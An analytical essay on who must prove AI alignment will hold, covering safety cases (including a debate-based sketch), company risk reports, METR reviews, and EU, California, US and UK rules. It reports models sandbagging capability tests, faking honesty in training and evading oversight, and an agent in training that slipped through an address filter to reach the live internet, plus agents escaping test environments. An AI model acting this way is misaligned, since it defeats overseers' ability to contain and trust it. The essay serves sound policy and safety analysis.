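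The developer also assumes that a model that fails in the tests would fail in use. The argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, so it works for a badly misaligned model too. But it stops working as models improve, and this can happen quickly. The table shows a model's chance of getting all ten steps right.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
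| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the model gets better, it begins to pass the tests, and the third sub-claim becomes false. The developer then no longer has a reason to say that the model couldn't copy itself, though passing the tests doesn't show that it would. The developer can write harder tests, which restores the argument until the model passes those as well. Meanwhile the fourth sub-claim gets weaker, because a more capable model is better at recognizing a test and failing it on purpose. Eventually the developer has a model that could do the harm and must explain why it won't. Unless outside safeguards are enough to stop it, the developer has to make the persistence claim about this one system, which is that its training gave it aims that will last in situations nobody tested.

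Developers are already running out of tests for some abilities. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, so they no longer register improvement.

### A case for alignment, step by step

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, worked out what a developer might say at that point. They imagine a company using an AI agent that is somewhat better than people at AI research to do that research. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

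People can't reliably grade work that is better than their own, so the developers train the agent by debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. They focus on one disputed part at a time until the remaining question is simple enough for a human, or a model that imitates one, to judge. If the scoring makes honesty the winning strategy, training the AIs to win should also train them to be honest.

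The top claim is that the agent won't cause an unacceptable outcome. It rests on four others:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few wrong answers.

The first claim fails if a debater avoids some winning moves in training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method yet, which they call a major gap.

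The second needs a mathematical proof about the rules of the debate, and judges whose mistakes don't all lean the same way. Developers could test the judges on mathematics, where they can check the answers. But judges who do well on mathematics may not do well on questions whose answers nobody can check. In experiments so far, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no extra information.

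The third claim concerns generalization. In use, the agent will meet questions unlike those in its training, and it may have only pretended to be honest to get through training. Buhl and colleagues don't assume that honesty would carry over by itself. In their proposal, developers keep putting the agent's answers and actions up for debate after training ends, and regularly retrain it on the results. They then have to assume only that the agent can't do much damage between updates.

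They borrow a way to measure this from Christiano. If ρ is the largest loss any single decision could cause, and k is the number of decisions before the next update, the amount at risk is roughly ρk. For example, if the worst decision would cost $1,000 and the developers retrain after every 100 decisions, about $100,000 is at risk. With a perfect training signal, the agent's total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, grows no faster than ρk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions doubles this limit, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves.

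None of this helps if one decision could release an engineered virus, because ρ would then be so large that no schedule of updates would be fast enough. Buhl and colleagues say that their third claim fails when even a few errors could do great harm. Developers would then need a guarantee that the agent wasn't faking its good conduct, and a weaker assurance that it could cope with unfamiliar situations. So in the cases that worry Soares, developers still face the problem that continuous training was supposed to avoid.

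For the fourth claim, they assume that every error is as harmful as it could be and that the errors might be part of a plan. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and goes wrong in one in every 1,000, it takes about ten bad actions. The claim holds if serious sabotage would require 50 bad actions, but not if it would require only one.

This case for alignment also relies on arguments from weakness. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent isn't *extremely* superhuman, so they think it couldn't manipulate its own training. They also suggest using capability tests to show that a model imitating the judges is too weak to scheme. Developers would have to replace both arguments as their systems became more capable.

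They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case from the sketch, though they hope better techniques will change this. How much better the techniques must be depends on the standard of proof. If each of the four claims had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 66% chance that all four were true. The agent might be harmless even if one were false, so the chance of safety would be at least 66%, which is enough for Soares. A regulator who wanted 99% from the argument alone would need each claim to be about 99.75% certain.

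*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases in general. Engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a product's life, but alignment researchers have tended to write theirs after development, to justify deployment. This is a serious weakness if the point is to meet a burden of proof, because a developer who starts late can look for reasons to continue instead of having to say early on which results would stop the project.

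### What the companies offer

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. This comes close to admitting that evidence from one level may not carry over to the next. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

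Anthropic publishes risk reports instead. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The misalignment section of the August 2026 report makes eight main claims and covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model the company had not released. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, the most important claim is the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight. Many of the later claims have the form "we would have seen this, and we haven't", so they are only as reliable as the first, much as clearing Bob of spying depended on how thoroughly the FBI had searched.

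Anthropic gives four reasons to think that it has not missed severe and widespread misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the details of its training, and its alignment tests. Buhl and colleagues point out that several flawed arguments can add up to a decent case if they are independent. If each of four independent arguments had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were wrong would be 0.16%. But if a hidden ability to evade oversight would defeat all four, and there is a 5% chance that the models have it, then the chance that all four are wrong is at least 5%, however many more arguments of the same kind the company adds.

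The argument from earlier models also assumes that newer ones resemble them because the company trained them in similar ways. This is the persistence claim applied to a small step between models. Elsewhere the company argues that current models are too weak to cause a catastrophe because they can't yet get enough steps right. The outside summary is positive about the attempt to formalize the risks but describes many of the arguments as "hand-wavy".

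METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed these reports. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier report, objects that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

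The main dispute then became how much AI had sped up research. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold for concern. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public report was arguably accurate, but it still understated the acceleration. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible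 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In a separate investigation, METR estimated that by October the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide for anyone to prove that the figure is above or below two, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Anthropic resolved the doubt in its own favour by writing "not yet" in August, when its own estimate was already close to the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the October evidence and the company's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

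These figures affect how long a safety case lasts, though none of them measures alignment. The August report covered about six months. If progress has doubled in speed, six months now bring as much change as a year used to, and an argument that the models are too weak to do harm goes out of date in half the time.

METR's investigation also shows the limits of inspection, the patent lawyers' remedy. Anthropic let METR see its internal data and interview its staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

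### What would support the failure claim

Pessimists could make their case by correctly predicting that alignment will break in a particular series of models as capability rises; they don't have to show that it fails in every system. They would first name the measure of capability, the measure of alignment, and the range in which they expect the break. Researchers would then give the same alignment training to models of increasing ability. The existing experiments in which bad behaviour spread from narrow training don't count as this kind of evidence, because the spread was caused by bad training rather than greater ability.

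Suppose the pessimists' theory gives a 70% chance of a break within the range they name, and the optimists' theory gives 5%. A break would then favor failure by 14 to 1, and would raise someone's probability of failure from 50% to 93%. If no break came, that would favor persistence by about 3 to 1, and the same person would drop to 24%. Pessimists who accepted these terms would be agreeing that a result could count against them, which they don't do when they say only that the break will come later.

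They could object that the break depends on conditions that no safe experiment can include. But researchers could sometimes recreate those conditions on a smaller scale. If the trouble starts when supervisors can't follow the work, researchers could have people who don't program supervise a model that does, then have expert programmers check the results. If it starts when a system learns on its own without limit, as Byrnes suspects, they could let models learn alone for a day, a week and a month, and test their alignment each time. A pessimist who thinks every such experiment leaves out the condition that causes the break needs to support that claim with a theory instead.

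A good theory can predict a sudden failure that nobody has seen. A slender steel column stays almost straight under a growing load and then buckles. Engineers can calculate the load at which this will happen from the steel and the column's shape and length, without testing a full-sized column. Doubling only the length reduces that load to a quarter. A comparable theory of alignment would explain why present techniques work and give the value of some measurable quantity at which they stop working. It would also have to predict some results correctly before researchers observed them.

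Soares's account of the attractor well gives a reason to expect a break but doesn't specify how much capability is too much, so it isn't a theory of this kind. The debate sketch is meant to argue for safety, but it does better in one respect because it specifies where its guarantee ends. A pessimist could use it to argue that a particular job, such as running a laboratory that handles viruses, allows too much damage between updates. This would show that the developer has no argument that alignment will hold there. It would not prove that alignment will fail, but a regulator may not need that proof.

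### Who is able to judge?

Someone would have to decide whether a safety case or an experiment was good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, telling better proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so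 few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were hard to distinguish statistically from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These figures are discouraging, though two researchers who make independent mistakes can agree only 53% of the time even when each picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. However, the test measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects were worth doing, and experts who shared a blind spot would agree and all be wrong. The 77% also comes from pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear, and a disputed safety case is unlikely to be that easy.

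A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model apparently couldn't search the web. People who spend weeks on a risk report should do better. But the results are a bad sign for plans in which AI systems take over alignment research, since those systems would have to choose which projects to pursue and recognize when one had succeeded. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because the assessment concerns Claude models.

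Judges matter less if the two sides agree beforehand on what a result would mean. Anyone can then check whether a model's alignment score fell within the range the pessimists had named. Choosing a score that measures alignment rather than politeness takes more skill, and the two sides would have to agree on one before anyone trained the models.

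## How do laws and company rules assign the burden?

Governments and companies have to decide with the evidence they have, even if the two sides haven't agreed on an experiment. When that evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on the rule they apply.

### One system under three rules

Suppose a company wants to build an AI system, and everyone who has examined it puts the chance that its alignment will fail at 10%. A regulator treats a claim as shown only if it is at least 95% probable. Nobody has therefore shown that the system is dangerous (10%) or that it is safe (90%). The regulator might have to apply any of these rules:

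- a permissive rule, which allows a system unless somebody shows that it is dangerous
- a strict rule, which forbids a system unless the company shows that it is safe
- a threshold rule, which allows any system below a set level of capability and applies the strict rule above that level

The company may build the system under the permissive rule but not under the strict one. Under the threshold rule, whether it may build depends on how capable the system is, even though the 10% estimate already accounts for that. The evidence is the same under all three rules, so someone who hears only the regulator's decision learns nothing about how safe the system is.

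The standard of proof and the definition of "dangerous" also matter. If the regulator required only a preponderance of the evidence, 90% would be enough, and the company could build even under the strict rule. If "dangerous" meant "more than 5% likely to fail", the company couldn't build even under the permissive rule, because everyone agrees that the risk is 10%.

To compare the consequences of getting it wrong, imagine 100 such systems in 100 separate worlds, so that a disaster in one doesn't affect the others. If the estimate is right, ten will fail. Suppose 60 of them are below the capability threshold. A good threshold might leave only one of the ten failures below it, while a threshold unrelated to the risk would leave about six. As before, B is the benefit of a system that works and L is the loss from one that fails.

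| Rule | Good systems built | Failures built | Good systems blocked | Net result if L = 9B | Net result if L = 99B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −900B |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold that tracks risk | 59 | 1 | 31 | +50B | −40B |
| Threshold that doesn't | 54 | 6 | 36 | 0 | −540B |

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a good system does good, the permissive and strict rules do equally well, and a threshold beats them only if it separates the risky systems from the safe ones. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the strict rule does best, because even with a good threshold, the one failure below it does more harm than the 59 working systems do good.

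### A ban until scientists agree

The best-known proposal for a strict rule is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released in October 2025. It is a petition with no legal force, and tens of thousands of people have signed it. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organizers' own polling, 64% agreed with the idea and 5% supported the status quo.

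Of the two conditions, only scientific consensus is a standard of proof, and it is a demanding one. In the example above, every expert agrees that the risk is 10%, but the ban would stay because they don't agree that the system is safe. The second condition, public support, makes sense as a matter of consent, since everyone would bear the risk. But public support is not evidence about alignment, and a company that proved its system perfectly safe might still have to wait for people to want it.

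The statement's ban would cover only superintelligence, so it would work as a threshold rule with a very high threshold. Before a company trained a system, someone would have to recognize that it was going to be superintelligent. If Soares is right that capabilities could jump during a single training run, a company could break the ban without expecting to.

### Europe's presumption

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold that is much lower and easier to measure. Under the Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that figure by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of text fragments it trains on, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion values and 10 trillion fragments, the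 total is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25

which is three times the threshold. If engineers later found a way to get the same abilities with a quarter of the computing, the new model would fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous. The threshold then starts to resemble the last row of the table.

A company can rebut the presumption. It has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and it may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands, so the company carries the burden of persuasion on this question.

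But a company that loses the argument may still sell the model. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. To get a model off the market, the Commission has to act. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", it can order the company to reduce the risk. So the company must prove that its model doesn't belong in the risky class, while the Commission must find grounds to stop it. The system with a 10% risk could go on sale while officials were still examining it.

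An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission may soon use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as this month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Act offers little protection against a system that causes harm before its release.

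### California's two bills

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

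During the debate, legislators changed what developers would have to show from "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose such a risk to "reasonable care" to prevent it. A company that had done everything it could and still couldn't tell whether its model was safe would have failed the earlier test but might have passed the final one. To win a lawsuit, the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation. In Walton's terms, the bill gave developers the burden of production and left the burden of persuasion with the state.

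Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. Supporters could answer that the bill would have produced some of that evidence by making companies test their models and record the results.

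A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps most of the earlier bill's duty to produce information but drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model above the same computing threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It must also tell the state about the risks of using its models internally. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

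Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that the system's 10% chance of causing mass casualties was unreasonable, and would probably have won. SB 53 instead requires the company to describe how it handles such risks and then do what it described. If its plan allows the release of a system with a 10% risk, the company may release it. Anyone who wants to stop the release has to rely on other laws, or on the published plan embarrassing the company.

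One of those other laws is ordinary liability, under which injured people can sue a company that was careless. Amodei wants to keep it, and doesn't want companies to escape it merely by complying with an AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. A lawsuit puts the burden of proof on the victims after the harm has happened. In the extreme case, human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages.

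### Washington and London

The United States has no comparable national law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the audits are to be independent, that the standards include protection against AI getting into systems it shouldn't, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

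Trump's statements in November fit that summary. Early in the month, Reuters quoted him as not minding guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". This is close to a purely permissive rule. A company may build a system that has a 10% chance of failing. An auditor might object, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the company.

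Some companies are asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026):

1. companies assess the risks of their models
2. outsiders test and audit them
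3. independent evaluators work inside the companies with the access of employees
4. a speed limit prevents AI from taking over its own improvement
5. the whole frontier advances at a controlled pace

Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Congress is still considering several proposals.

Britain's position sounds stricter but is less definite. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. It wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for a law in September. The principle of human control could be read strictly, as requiring a company to show before training that people would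 be able to control the result, or permissively, as requiring it only to give up projects that threaten control once somebody has identified them. The government hasn't said who must show that control will last, so the principle doesn't determine what should happen when the evidence is unclear.

### The companies' thresholds

The clearest threshold rules come from the companies themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may not release a model with "High" capability in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also put safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

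A capability threshold needs a second rule for models that may or may not have crossed it. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in all its earlier models. It could not rule it out in Opus 4, so it adopted the safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

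Anthropic had put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, but the consequence of not meeting it was mild. The company could still sell the model if it added filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security to prevent theft. This case therefore doesn't show what a company would do if failing to rule out a danger meant cancelling the model.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic went further and announced in a filing for investors that it had met another threshold in its policy, the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Its dispute with METR over whether "not yet" was fair was about this threshold. Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either kind of evidence.

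This is an important concession to the pessimists. A company that may count only what it has observed will recognize a sudden change in capabilities after it has happened, while a company that counts its expectations can act earlier. But expectations are easier to revise than measurements, and the company that forms them also bears the consequences.

The same conflict of interest affects any threshold that a company enforces on itself. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, outside organizations tested its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and whether it deliberately hid its abilities. No outside organization tested its ability to improve AI. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to help with this problem, and Anthropic has started working with some.

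In its August 18, 2026 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI treated uncertainty much as Anthropic had. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, then an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before. The company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks without waiting to establish that Astra had reached that level.

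### Stopping after an incident, and before one

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing training and evaluation of its top models because an argument for safety had failed. On September 20, an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web with no connection to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a computer can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

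The company stopped the training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked the system again to look for others. This shifted the burden of proof, because training had previously continued unless somebody found a problem, and now it could not resume until somebody showed that the problem was gone. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training.

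A safety case is supposed to work this way, since a developer who has written down an assumption knows what to do when it proves false. The model found the mistake before the reviewers did, which is less reassuring. OpenAI also had to show only that the container no longer leaked before resuming, and did not have to show that the agent had stopped looking for leaks.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for those models than it had at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees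 from building more capable models to projects that include alignment.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks. The low figure is less surprising because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped.

The delay does almost nothing to postpone danger, but it can still be worthwhile for what people learn during it. If 100 people worked on alignment for those six weeks, they would do about 11 and a half years of work in total. Whether that is enough depends on what they find. A strict rule would require a minimum result rather than a minimum time such as "at least six weeks".

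Anthropic has also started to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period gives people time to discover a problem, but it doesn't require anyone to show that there isn't one. The rule is permissive because the company goes ahead if nobody finds a problem in that time.

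Amodei's general position has the same default. In the essay, he says that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anyone who wants Anthropic to stop therefore has to convince it that safe AI is impossible, a much stronger claim than Soares makes. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI can be built safely.

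### Which rules ask about alignment?

Most of these rules do not depend on the dispute over the sharp left turn. They concern capability and misuse, such as how much computing a model used and whether it can break into computers or help someone make a weapon. A different kind of rule would allow the next step only if there was evidence that the model will do what its developers intend.

| Rule | What a company must show about alignment |
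|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (petition) | Enough to bring scientists to a consensus on safety and control |
| EU AI Act (in force) | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks, including loss of control |
| SB 53 (in force) | No particular result, but it must disclose how it handles models that get around oversight |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (company policy) | Nothing to trigger the rule, since the thresholds measure capabilities |
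| OpenAI's check on Astra (company policy) | Acceptable results on alignment tests before wider use inside the company |
| Anthropic's training delay (company decision) | A higher standard than before, which the company sets and judges |

Only the last two make a company's next step depend directly on evidence about alignment, and in both cases the company decides whether the evidence is good enough. Lehane describes OpenAI's check as a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate", but doesn't specify a score that would stop a model from passing. In its November account of its safeguards, OpenAI places alignment testing at the stage when its own staff start using a model. Before that, during research, the main safeguard is containment. That order is sensible if containment works, but the September incident happened during training.

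The EU comes closest to a legal requirement. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four risks that they must always examine: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, promise to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. But the company makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, and it is up to the Commission to challenge it.

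SB 53 requires a company to tell the state if a model deceives the company to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. These reports would give the public some evidence about the claim that alignment will fail to keep pace, and they would come from the companies most likely to have that evidence. But a company can report deception only if it notices it.

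It makes sense to start with capabilities, because a developer can test whether a model can find a security flaw, and a model that can't do much harm is limited in the same way if it is misaligned. Under OpenAI's framework, a company that has to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model might well have to consider the model's motives. But the capability threshold that triggers this duty treats two equally capable models alike, even if one defers to its users and the other would deceive them given the chance. The threshold therefore tracks only part of the risk in the table of 100 systems.

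So neither Soares nor Pope could change much in current law by winning the argument. If Pope proved that alignment would last, a new model trained with more than 10^25 operations would still fall under the EU's presumption, and OpenAI would still need safeguards against people misusing Astra. If Soares proved that alignment would fail, SB 53 would not give California the power to stop the next training run.

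OpenAI has proposed moving toward the second kind of rule. In September it published early guidelines for safety cases during training, which include how a company should investigate incidents of misalignment. Lehane would go further and require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that they have effective safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

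That criterion is close to what the optimists and pessimists disagree about, because both expect trouble once people can no longer tell good work from bad. However, OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which wouldn't measure whether anyone could follow the model's work. Constantin also notes that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a rule that companies must show their safeguards before going on is a real burden of proof, even though it still lacks a standard and a judge.

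### Would development just move elsewhere?

The usual objection to all these rules is that a burden on one company or country sends the work to another. Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his September essay before the training delay, that not building AI could hand it to authoritarian powers. Lehane wants rules that don't drive innovation overseas. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", which is why it wants rules that everyone shares.

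The competitive harm from a delay depends on who is delayed. Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than 6 to 12 months. If one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. If all the American companies wait six weeks, they use up 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but their positions relative to one another don't change. The objection is therefore much stronger against a voluntary pause by one company than against a national law.

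Amodei's reply to the argument about China is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on chips. Mowshowitz accepts this reply, and both support three bills that would tighten those controls. The reply works for short delays, but it would work for a ban lasting many years only if the controls held for just as long or China agreed to stop too.

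The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they built it, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving abroad. It could stop selling in Europe, but it would lose a very large market. This gives the EU influence over the models that companies sell there, but much less over a model that a company keeps for its own research in another country. A system that speeds up AI research might matter most when a company uses it internally in this way.

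Another reply is that caution spreads from one company to others, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Investors also didn't seem to punish the training delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence. Mowshowitz likes the practice but doubts the strategy, because a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race. He thinks even Anthropic's standard is far too low, in which case persuading everyone to match it would not be enough.

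Some companies' rules depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and doesn't add much to the overall risk. This is reasonable from the company's point of view, since withholding its model would do little good once a similar one was available. But it means a company's burden of proof can fall to about the level of its least careful competitor.

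Shared rules would remove that problem if anyone could enforce them. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement among competitors may be hard to reach. Each company would have to trust the others to stop, and would gain by continuing in secret. Governments could inspect data centres and punish cheating within their own borders, but they face the same difficulty with each other. So far, the White House has arranged a hotline with China so that each country can warn the other of AI incidents, but neither has to show the other that a system is safe before building it.
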